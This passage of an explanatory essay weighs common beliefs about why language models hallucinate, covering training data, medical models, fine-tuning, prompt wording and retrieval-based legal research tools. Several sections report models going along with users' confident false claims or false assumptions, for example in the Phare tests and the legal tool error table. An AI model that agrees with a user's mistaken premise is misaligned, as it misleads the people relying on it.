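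**error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap**

When the number of statements, N, is 1,000, the term containing N is about 240 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same singleton rate and no calibration gap, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million statements and about 18% for 100 million.

The proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement describes a program that memorises every birthday in the text, including the 200 singletons, and still has an error rate of about 20% when N is large. It gets the singletons right, and all its errors are about people whose birthdays are not in the text. The number of singletons only indicates how many such people there are.

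Abstention changes the result less than one might expect. The training text may contain many replies of "I don't know", which count as valid. Where they replace answers, they lower the bound, because the singleton rate counts only answers. But a calibrated base model will abstain about as often as its training text does, which may be much less often than it lacks the answer. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but its calibration gap would usually be so large that the theorem would not rule it out. The theorem therefore allows for an assistant that abstains whenever it doesn't know a birthday, and shows only that pretraining will not produce one. Post-training could, though developers often score models in ways that discourage abstention.

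Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. They also note that the singleton rate does not explain the invented books and papers for which models are notorious. Real books and papers are mentioned repeatedly, on personal web pages and in other people's reference lists, so few should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

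Some errors have even less to do with missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3. Models receive words as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and found one D. If the two models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, data can't explain the difference.

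### What is right in the belief

Errors in training text do make hallucination worse. Models repeat falsehoods they were trained on, including popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories, although post-training removes some of these. Kalai and colleagues leave this effect out of their proof because it is obvious, and they expect it to raise error rates above their bound.

Training text can also mislead a model without containing anything false. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) studies Olmo-7B, an open model whose training corpus is public, so its errors can be traced back to the text. In one example, the model was asked to name a successful singer born in New York, with a name beginning with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but Olmo-7B named singers born elsewhere. It responded to "successful singer" and "El" but ignored the birthplace. Adding that the singer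 had never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely, apparently because he wrote songs for the film.

Sun and colleagues measure an association by how much more likely certain words become in the output when the input contains a particular combination of words, which need not be next to each other. A hallucination occurs when the associations that favour a false continuation outweigh those that favour the true one. If the false associations are much stronger, the model makes the same error confidently and repeatedly. If the true and false associations are about equally strong, the output depends on chance. For a rare fact, both may be close to zero, which would explain why DeepSeek gave a different birthday for Kalai each time.

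This account is considerably simplified. Adding up associations is valid only if the parts of the input occur independently, which they rarely do in real sentences, and Sun and colleagues present their explanation of the various causes as an intuition rather than a proof. Their experiments are more persuasive. They placed random pieces of a prompt in many new contexts and recorded which ones repeatedly produced the same false words. This method found more of the real triggers than standard techniques did, and the associations also appeared in the training corpus.

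Here the training data caused the error even though it was not bad data. Every sentence in the corpus that connects Elton John with *The Lion King* may be true, so someone removing falsehoods from the corpus would keep them all.

A model may also have learned a fact and still fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models to separate facts they had never stored from facts they had stored but could not recall. When GPT-5.2 gave a wrong answer, failed recall was the reason over 70% of the time, and the stronger a model was, the more of its errors had this cause. Models that had stored nearly all the facts still failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly, but only 11–12% when they could reason first. They had particular trouble with less popular facts and with questions about a fact in the reverse direction.

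These results are compatible with the singleton bound, because reasoning cannot recover a birthday that the training text never contained. But they weaken the idea that gaps in the text explain most errors in leading models. People who blame missing data are right that rare facts cause trouble, but the text contained many of these facts and the models learned them.

### Do medical models hallucinate less about medicine?

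If models hallucinate about medicine because they have seen too little medical text, training them on more of it should help. Along with their survey, Kim and colleagues compared general and medical models on Med-HALT, a set of seven tests for medical hallucination. The reasoning tests include nonsensical medical questions, multiple-choice questions with no correct option, and suggested answers that may be wrong. The memory tests include tasks such as giving a paper's title from its number in PubMed, a database of medical research.

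| Models | Responses without hallucination |
|---|---|
| Seven general models (median) | 76.6% |
| Four medical models (median) | 51.3% |
| Medical models such as MedGemma (range) | 28.6–61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the question | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to reason step by step | over 97% |

The medical models did worse, with medians about 25 percentage points apart (95% confidence interval 19 to 31). In an earlier round, two older medical models, PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca, hallucinated in about 60% of their responses, far more often than general models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

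In that round, Kim and colleagues tested the models under five conditions: the question alone, instructions to act as a medical expert and avoid assumptions, instructions to think step by step, facts from a medical knowledge graph (a database of linked concepts), and results from a Google search. Step-by-step reasoning helped most consistently, and in the later tests it significantly reduced hallucination in 86% of comparisons. The expert instructions helped somewhat. Search gave Gemini 2.0 Thinking the best result of any model but helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 less. Supplied facts were less useful when a model had trouble reconciling them with what it had already learned.

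Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to gaps in knowledge. These percentages are rough, because such judgements are difficult. When seven annotators with medical training labelled hallucinations in responses to published case reports, their agreement on the type of hallucination was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, the percentages are consistent with the benefit from step-by-step reasoning, which adds no medical knowledge.

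The comparison does not show that medical training made the models worse. Two of the medical models, MedAlpaca and AlphaCare, have 13 billion weights each and build on early versions of Llama, while most of their rivals were the leading general models of 2024 and 2025. A fair test would compare the same model before and after medical training. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from broad knowledge and reasoning rather than from specialisation, but their results would look much the same if the medical models did worse only because they were smaller and older. All the models are now old, and developers have replaced the general ones several times.

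A newer comparison had a similar result. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarises a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* that compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on every evaluation, including 500 examination questions and real queries that clinicians rated. As heise's *Medicine* notes, providers of specialised tools promise that medical training data or retrieval makes their products ideal for medicine. The study tested the quality of whole products' answers, so it can't isolate the effect of medical training or show which group hallucinated more. Still, hospitals have good reason to ask for test results before paying extra for a medical model.

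### What cleaning, adding and fine-tuning can fix

Cleaning the training text works best against falsehoods that many pages repeat, since a model can learn these as firmly as truths. It does not supply missing facts or remove misleading associations between true sentences. The singleton bound holds even for perfectly clean text, so cleaning would not get a base model below it. Modern corpora are also too large to check by hand, and the one used to train Olmo-7B contains about 3 trillion tokens.

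Adding text helps if it repeats the facts that people ask about. Base models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in their training text. A list of approved drugs is finite, so developers could make sure that every entry appears many times. But a large new batch of obituaries or council minutes would contain many facts that appear nowhere else, so the singleton rate might not fall. Some facts, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it, will always be missing, and abstention is the only remedy for these.

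Organisations that can't repeat pretraining may fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can help with particular tasks, such as extracting information from health records, but using it to teach new facts is riskier. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) sorted simple factual questions into those a model always answered correctly (known facts) and those it never did (new facts). They fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other known facts. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5, a small model with 1.5 billion weights.

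| Training method | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known facts only | – | 96% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known and new facts | 95% | 78% |
| Updating only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| Self-distillation | almost as many as with ordinary fine-tuning | 91% |

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model first learned the question format, and its score on the other known facts rose to 93%. The score then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such drop, so the new facts were responsible rather than fine-tuning itself.

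Both remedies in the table limit the damage, but only self-distillation lets the model learn new facts. In self-distillation, the researchers save a copy of the model early in training and penalise later versions when their probabilities differ from the copy's. The other remedy, updating only the attention layers, which pass information between words, suits a company that wants to change a model's format or style but not its knowledge.

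To find out why new facts displace old ones, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Learning a million realistic names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily from 2 points to 10 as the names became more realistic. The researchers conclude that a new fact interferes with old facts about similar names, so learning about Bergadena can change the model's answer about Milan. If this holds in medicine, teaching a model about new drugs could make it less accurate about older ones with similar names, but the researchers didn't test that.

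The results also count against another explanation, that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to answer even when it lacks the information. The random codes were just as unfamiliar as the realistic names, yet they did little harm. But Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so the test would not detect whether the model had become more likely to guess on questions it could never answer.

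The damage was smaller in more realistic conditions. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, the model's score on known facts fell 2.6 points, leaving it 7.4 points below the highest score in any run. With self-distillation, the score rose 3.1 points from its starting level, and the model's general answers were slightly better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

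The mix of facts matters as well. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a study from Huawei, found that hallucination increased when everything in one category of the fine-tuning data was new to the model. This mattered more than the overall share of new facts. After such training, the model paid less attention to the names in a question and relied more on the surrounding words. Adding a small number of familiar facts late in training largely reversed the effect. An organisation that fine-tunes a model only on unfamiliar facts about its newest products therefore creates the conditions in which the researchers saw hallucination rise.

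## The belief that users write bad prompts

The prompt is an attractive thing to blame because any user can change it for free, while only developers can change the training text. The belief is also partly true, because a question that leaves out something important will often get a poor answer. Whether better wording also stops a model from inventing facts needs to be tested.

### A headline and the paper behind it

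An October 2025 Notebookcheck article, *Study finds*, was headlined "Users are the real cause of AI hallucinations". According to the article, AI is more likely to hallucinate when prompts are unclear, impolite or ungrammatical. It advised readers to use complete sentences, proper grammar and a polite tone.

The paper behind the headline, *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025), examines whether customers write differently to a chatbot than to a human agent. It does not contain the word "hallucination". Zhang and Yu, both researchers at Amazon, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score messages from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary than messages to chatbots. The two groups did not differ significantly in clarity, information or strength of emotion.

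The researchers then tested how style affects sorting a customer's first message by intent, which the system must do to handle it correctly. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 13,000 messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. One remedy was to add rewritten training messages, some blunter than the originals and some more polished. In the paper's example, a polite request for help with a trip to Paris becomes "paris next month. flights hotels?" Training on all three styles raised accuracy by 2.9%. Training on the blunt versions alone lowered it by 2.6%, even though they looked most like real messages to chatbots.

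The other remedy left the model unchanged. Claude rewrote the blunter test messages in the style customers use with human agents, and the model sorted them. Accuracy fell by 1.9%. All these changes are relative, and the paper omits the underlying scores for privacy reasons. If the original accuracy had been 80%, the varied training would have raised it to about 82.3% and the rewriting would have lowered it to about 78.5%.

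| | The paper | The news article |
|---|---|---|
| What it is about | How accurately a model sorts messages by intent | How often AI makes things up |
| How people write to chatbots | More bluntly, but just as clearly | More bluntly, with unclear input named as a cause of hallucination |
| Effect of a more polished style | Automatic rewriting lowered accuracy by 1.9% | Reports the drop, then advises readers to write more politely |
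| Who can apply the remedy that worked | Developers, through more varied training | Developers, but also users |

A model that files a refund request under deliveries has misread the message but hasn't invented anything. The misreading could lead to a false answer later in the conversation, but Zhang and Yu did not test that. Their rewriting experiment is also an imperfect test of the article's advice, because a program that rewrites a message may lose a clue to its meaning, while a customer who writes politely from the start knows what the message means. Still, the paper gives no reason to think that politeness reduces hallucination, and its most relevant experiment offers slight evidence of the opposite.

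Researchers have tested politeness more directly, with conflicting results. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. It got 80.8% right when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, a difference of two questions. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used 1,446 questions in six subjects and ran each one ten times. Their polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and their rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Rudeness significantly lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout on some humanities subjects but hardly affected Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the researchers pooled the subjects, the effects mostly disappeared. These studies give companies little reason to train staff to write polite prompts, but they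 can't show whether tone affects how often a model invents an answer, because both made the model choose from a list.

### Dividing the blame between prompt and model

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, tried to measure how much of the problem comes from prompts and how much from models. They gave five open models the same tasks in five kinds of prompt, which only asked the question, added worked examples, asked for a factually correct answer, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or were deliberately vague or misleading. Vague prompts led to hallucinations in 38.3% of answers and step-by-step prompts in 18.1%.

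From such rates the researchers calculate two scores. Prompt sensitivity shows how much one model's hallucination rate changes with the prompt:

**prompt sensitivity = average distance between the model's rate for each prompt and its mean rate over all prompts**

If a model hallucinates in 20%, 30% and 40% of its answers to three kinds of prompt, its mean rate is 30%. The three rates are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points from that mean, and the model's prompt sensitivity is the average of these distances, about 6.7 points, or 0.067. Model variability is the average distance between each model's rate and the mean rate of all the models, with the prompt held fixed.

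| Model | Prompt sensitivity | Model variability | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (13B) | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed |
| Gwen | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed |
| Mistral 7B | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |

The labels are less exact than they look. A score is high or low relative to the median of these five models, so about half of them will always be "high", however small the differences. LLaMA 2 could lose its prompt-dominant label if the study used a different set of models. Mistral 7B is below both medians, so the study's own rule makes it "unclassified" rather than mixed. The formula for model variability gives one figure per prompt, but the study reports one per model.

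The study also gives hallucination rates for GPT-4 but later lists GPT-4 among the models it did not evaluate. A caption describes the type of prompt as having only a weak effect, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 38.3% to 18.1%. One example of a vague prompt asks about "the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva", but this is a clear question with a mistake in it.

Even if the figures were flawless, high prompt sensitivity would not show that users are at fault. All five models received the same prompts, and LLaMA 2's hallucination rate varied more than DeepSeek's. One could just as well conclude that LLaMA 2 is bad at handling ordinary variation in how people write, which is a weakness of the model. Zhang and Yu treated variation in style this way when they changed the training rather than trying to change how customers write.

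The benefit of step-by-step prompts is more believable, because they also helped in Kim and colleagues' medical tests. But Anh-Hoang and colleagues found that when a model lacked the relevant knowledge, these prompts could lead it to produce a longer and more elaborate justification of a false answer.

### False assumptions

The content of a prompt can matter much more than its politeness. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) combined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 plausible but nonexistent ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They asked models about these in several ways and counted every answer except an abstention as a hallucination. The table shows the rates for invented terms.

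| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what the term means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |

Both questions are short, clear and grammatical. The one about meaning presupposes that the term exists, and for Gemini 3.6 Flash this made hallucination more than six times as likely. This is good evidence that prompts matter, and it suggests that it is useful to ask whether something exists before asking about it. But someone who finds an unfamiliar term in a colleague's report will ask what it means, and has no reason to suspect that it is made up. Abstentions also need checking, since 11 of the 64 that Jung and Gonen examined by hand contained a false claim about something related.

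A user can also state the false assumption outright. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, presented 17 models with conspiracy theories, medical myths and other false claims, and varied how sure the user sounded with openings such as "Could it be true that" and "I firmly believe that". Ten models were significantly worse at rejecting the claim when the user sounded confident, with drops of up to 15%.

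In a separate test, the researchers asked models questions drawn from satirical news, with standing instructions that either requested a brief answer or did not mention length. One question asked which country would send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, and a model described in detail a supposed secret agreement between France and Italy. Requesting a brief answer significantly reduced 11 models' resistance to such questions, by up to 20%.

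| Significantly affected by | Models |
|---|---|
| Both a confident user and a demand for brevity | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) |
| A confident user only | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek V3 (original version) |
| A demand for brevity only | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick |
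| Neither | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

The same wording therefore harmed some models and not others. The Claude and large Llama models resisted confident users, and Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, sees this as a sign that developers can reduce the problem in training. He explains the effect of brevity by saying that correcting a false assumption takes more words than going along with it. He adds that many applications ask for short answers to save money and time. In those applications, the harmful instruction comes from whoever set up the product, and the user may never see it.

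All 17 models are now old, but newer models still have the problem. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports on a later round of the same tests that included reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning models were better at refuting a false claim when the user stated it openly, but had no significant advantage when the question subtly assumed it.

### Clear requests for things that do not exist

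Programming is a good test of whether clear prompts are enough to prevent fabrication, because programmers tend to ask for exactly what they want. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy and gave them to 17 open models. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, while others named a software package that nobody had published. The models made up solutions 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. Most of the remaining answers avoided the trap another way, for instance by correcting a misspelled name.

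In one request, a programmer on a deadline asked for help loading a program's settings from a file with dotenv-vault-lite, supposedly a package on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. The package doesn't exist, but DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. The prompt names the tool, the task and the reason for the hurry, so a course in clear prompting could hardly improve it. The programmer's mistake was to believe that the package existed, which a look at npm would have corrected. Such errors are also a security risk, because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models keep inventing.

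Models caught visible mistakes much more often. They invented code in 14% of cases when a real package's name was misspelled, but in 94% when the prompt named a fictional npm package with no spelling errors. Users who misspelled a real name were therefore less likely to get invented code than users who carefully typed a wrong one.

Dasu and colleagues also calculated that the choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model only 15%. The requests differed mainly in what they asked for, such as a fictional package or an impossible algorithm, and much less in how well they were written. The 34% figure therefore shows that some subjects are far riskier than others, and it gives little support to the belief that users write bad prompts.

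Wording did make some difference. Requests presented as examples for internal documentation led to hallucination 64% of the time, compared with 44% for casual "quick question" prompts and 43% for prompts from someone learning the language. The gap of about 21 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 34) is uncertain, partly because each request appeared in only one of these forms. If the gap is real, it counts against the advice to sound more professional, since models were more likely to question a beginner's request than a routine work assignment.

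### Telling a model not to make things up

Many people add an instruction to be truthful. A similar instruction did not stop DeepSeek-V3 from inventing birthdays for Kalai. *HACK* (2025) studies errors on questions that a model has the knowledge to answer. Its baseline is ten prompts that explicitly demand accuracy and truthfulness, chosen as harmless conditions under which such errors might still occur.

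Prompts that change how a model works on a question seem to help more than appeals to honesty. *Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) tested a prompt that made Qwen2.5 show its reasoning and reflect on it. Hallucinations in 450 answers fell from 124 (27.6%) to 101 (22.4%). That is a useful reduction for one extra paragraph of text, but more than four fifths of the hallucinations remained.

An instruction not to invent things also relies on the model being able to detect when it is inventing. In the programming tests, 19% of the hallucinated answers included a warning that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but supplied the code anyway. A firmer instruction might turn some of these into refusals, but it is less likely to help with the 66% that contained no warning. Prompts that state a penalty for wrong answers are more promising, but they work by changing how the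 model weighs guessing against abstaining.

### The user-error argument

*Hallucination as a User Error*, a July 2025 post on Economist Writing Every Day, predicts that people will increasingly blame hallucinations on the user, who should have chosen a better model, written a better prompt, or known not to give a language model that task. The post compares this to using a screwdriver to drill a hole. Its author had co-written a study of invented citations in economics, and was responding to a critic who complained that the study tested only GPT-4o, a model the critic almost never used. The author remarks that people are always looking for someone to blame, and predicts this shift more than endorses it.

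The advice about models is sound but incomplete. Hallucination rates in the programming tests ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B, while the gap between different ways of presenting a request was only about 21 points. But it isn't obvious which model is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest of the 17 models, hallucinated more often than a Qwen model about a twentieth of its size. Even MiniMax-M3 claimed that a fictional package, supposedly for making web pages safer, came from Microsoft.

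Choosing the right task is harder than the comparison with tools suggests. Someone who tries to drill with a screwdriver finds out at once that it doesn't work, but a programmer who asks a model how to use a package gets the same kind of answer whether or not the package exists. When Dasu and colleagues gave the models similar requests that were possible to fulfil, 95% of the answers were correct. "Explain how to use this package" is therefore a suitable task only for some package names, and the user may not know which.

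Better prompts lower the hallucination rate, but they don't mark the answers that are still wrong. If a prompt reduces hallucinations from 276 to 224 in every 1,000 answers, as Qwen2.5's results would imply, the user still has to check all 1,000. People also tend to rewrite a prompt only after they notice a problem, so they are unlikely to rewrite one that produced a convincing falsehood.

### Prompt training as a company's main remedy

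Some business advisers want companies to invest in users' skills. AI4SP is an advisory firm that also runs an online test of digital skills. In its podcast episode *AI Hallucinations*, the founder says that 95% of hallucinations are preventable and that user error causes nearly a third of incorrect answers. The firm doesn't explain how it got either figure. Its description of the episode also says that "most" hallucinations start with users, which is inconsistent with the founder's figure of nearly a third.

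Much of what AI4SP calls user error has little to do with wording. In one of its examples, a company assistant has two documents with different prices for the same product because nobody replaced the old one properly. Staff can't fix that by asking a better question. Another example is a report by Deloitte for the Australian government that contained invented references. AI4SP suggests that Deloitte should have told the model to search only verified legal databases, cite only what it found there, and say so if it found nothing. This might well have helped, but it combines a prompt with access to documents and permission to abstain.

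The firm's warning against asking for a particular conclusion is better supported than its other advice on prompts. A request for a report "proving" that remote work is more productive resembles the confident claims that misled ten of the models in *Phare*. The firm also recommends checking one chatbot's answer with others. That would catch some errors, but 33 of the 270 impossible programming requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. Asking the second chatbot whether the package exists should work better than giving it the same task.

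A short course could reasonably teach employees to ask whether a thing exists, keep their own opinion out of the question, let the model say it doesn't know, and ask for reasoning when the problem needs it. Lessons in grammar and politeness would be hard to justify. Before paying for any course, a company should look at the standing instructions in its own products. Removing an instruction to be brief takes one person a few minutes and affects every conversation, whereas a trained employee has to remember the lesson each time.

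A company that relied mainly on prompt training would still depend on checks that it might be tempted to cut. AI4SP itself reports that fewer than 30% of the people who took its skills test could reliably detect incorrect answers. None of these studies trained employees in prompting and then counted the hallucinations in their work. A company that buys such training would therefore have to measure the effect, for example by comparing the errors of trained and untrained staff on the same tasks.

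## The belief that access to documents stops hallucination

Some of the computer engineering students surveyed by Shoufan and Esmaeil pictured a chatbot as a search engine that makes something up when its database has no answer. A few others blamed hallucination on the lack of any database. One wrote that a model's responses "are not retrieved from a database". The two groups disagree about how a model works, but both views suggest the same remedy, giving the model documents to look things up in.

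Even a large collection of accurate documents does not completely prevent hallucination, because the model still has to write the answer, and the documents are only part of its input. People who believe otherwise picture the model as a search engine that invents things only when a search finds nothing. Casetext, a legal software company, made a similar argument in 2023 when it said that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts" because it answered from reliable sources or not at all.

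### How retrieval works and where it fails

A product with retrieval finds documents for the model's input by comparing the user's question with the documents in its collection. It may match keywords or use embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares answering with retrieved documents to an open-book exam. Without documents, a model may know when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* but give a plausible, wrong year for an obscure case. With the court record in its input, it only has to copy the date.

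The search may find the wrong document. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. The tool relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. Better search would help here, but a larger collection might only add more similar-sounding texts.

The document may also be out of date. When asked which legal standard applies to abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that was still valid. But it took its answer from that case's description of an older ruling, which the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. A complete collection of court decisions makes this problem worse because it contains a lot of law that no longer applies.

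A model may still misread the right document. Westlaw's research tool stated that a court had recognised players' rights to the digital goods they made in the game Second Life, but the passage it cited described only an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. Another tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave the overturned abortion standard as current law and cited three articles that discussed its reversal, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow its training data rather than the retrieved text when that data contains far more writing about a general rule than about an exception.

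Finally, the documents may not contain the answer. A search by similarity can return the closest match even when nothing in the collection is relevant, so the model may have no sign that the search failed. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case that a different judge decided, probably because the plaintiff was William Luther and the short text used the word "judge" nine times. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a similar failure in Anna Guo and Arthur Souza Rodrigues's tests of contract analysis. When they removed information from a document, such as the limit on a company's liability, AI tools made up an answer instead of reporting that the information was missing.

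### Testing "hallucination-free" legal research

Legal research should suit retrieval well, because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate the American market, own huge edited collections of cases and statutes. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

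Magesh and colleagues tested these claims in spring 2024 with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they couldn't pick ones the tools had failed. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false assumption, such as a request for a case showing that pedestrians can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

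The researchers counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. For example, a response that correctly said the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona* instead of the right case, *Obergefell v. Hodges*, would count as a hallucination, because *Miranda* does not support the claim. Refusals and responses with no source counted as incomplete.

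| Tool | Correct, with a valid source | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, which had no documents to consult, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. Westlaw's tool, which hallucinated on 33%, appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two is the closest the study comes to testing one model with and without retrieval. But the researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably encouraged it to guess. It might have hallucinated less if it had been allowed to abstain.

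Some of the benefit also came from the tools answering fewer questions. Among complete responses, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI but around 45% for the two Thomson Reuters products. Magesh and colleagues found that when these two products answered, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make an error. If errors were spread evenly through the text, a tool with Lexis+ AI's error rate per word would hallucinate in about 26% of 350-word answers. Length could explain roughly half the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

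The questions were deliberately difficult, and Magesh and colleagues do not present their figures as the rates a lawyer would encounter in ordinary work. The grading also required judgement, and when a fourth person independently graded 48 responses, their grades matched the original ones 85% of the time. These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but the results still contradict the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucination.

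The researchers then compared the hallucinated responses with the documents each tool had retrieved. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a hallucination. The columns add up to more than 100% because a hallucination could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
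| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly about the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The 47% for Lexis+ AI represents only about 16 responses, so small differences mean little. Still, the two main products seem to need different fixes. Better search would have prevented many of Lexis+ AI's errors. Westlaw's tool often found useful documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them, a kind of error that the search-engine picture doesn't account for.

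### The companies' replies

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides and articles written for practising lawyers. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports the company's objection that this was the wrong product for the questions. The objection was reasonable, and it would explain why the product so often failed to answer. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that it hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

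Replying to the new results, Thomson Reuters said the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests and attributed the difference partly to question types that its customers rarely ask. Both figures could be right, since easier questions would produce better results. But Magesh and colleagues point out that the companies published no benchmark results, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the questions. Even at 90% accuracy, one answer in ten would be inaccurate, which is far from "nearly zero".

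The executive who used that phrase, Mike Dahn, had been talking about invented cases and statutes. LexisNexis defended its own claim similarly. Its chief product officer said "linked" meant that users could open the cited document, and that the product marked any citation it could not validate. He also said that an upgrade in late April 2024 had addressed many of the problems. The companies may have been nearly right about invented citations, because most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe involve real cases. But a link to a real case, such as *Luther v. Locke*, doesn't help someone who asked about a judge who never existed.

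LexisNexis also used the study in its marketing. *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* emphasized that the company's product gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

The advertising later became more cautious. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) traced the changes through archived web pages. LexisNexis replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of a 2024 post, although the old wording remains in the web address. Other suppliers adopted the slogan "trust but verify". Harvey, another legal AI company, seems never to have promised perfection, and it published its own measurements of hallucination. Dahn (2024) wrote for Thomson Reuters, in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, that errors are difficult to eliminate even with retrieval, and that users would have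 to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors.

### Newer products

All the products in the Stanford study have changed since 2024, and LLRX argues that the study's rates are no longer fair evidence against the industry. Newer tests are therefore more useful to a buyer, although they measure somewhat different things.

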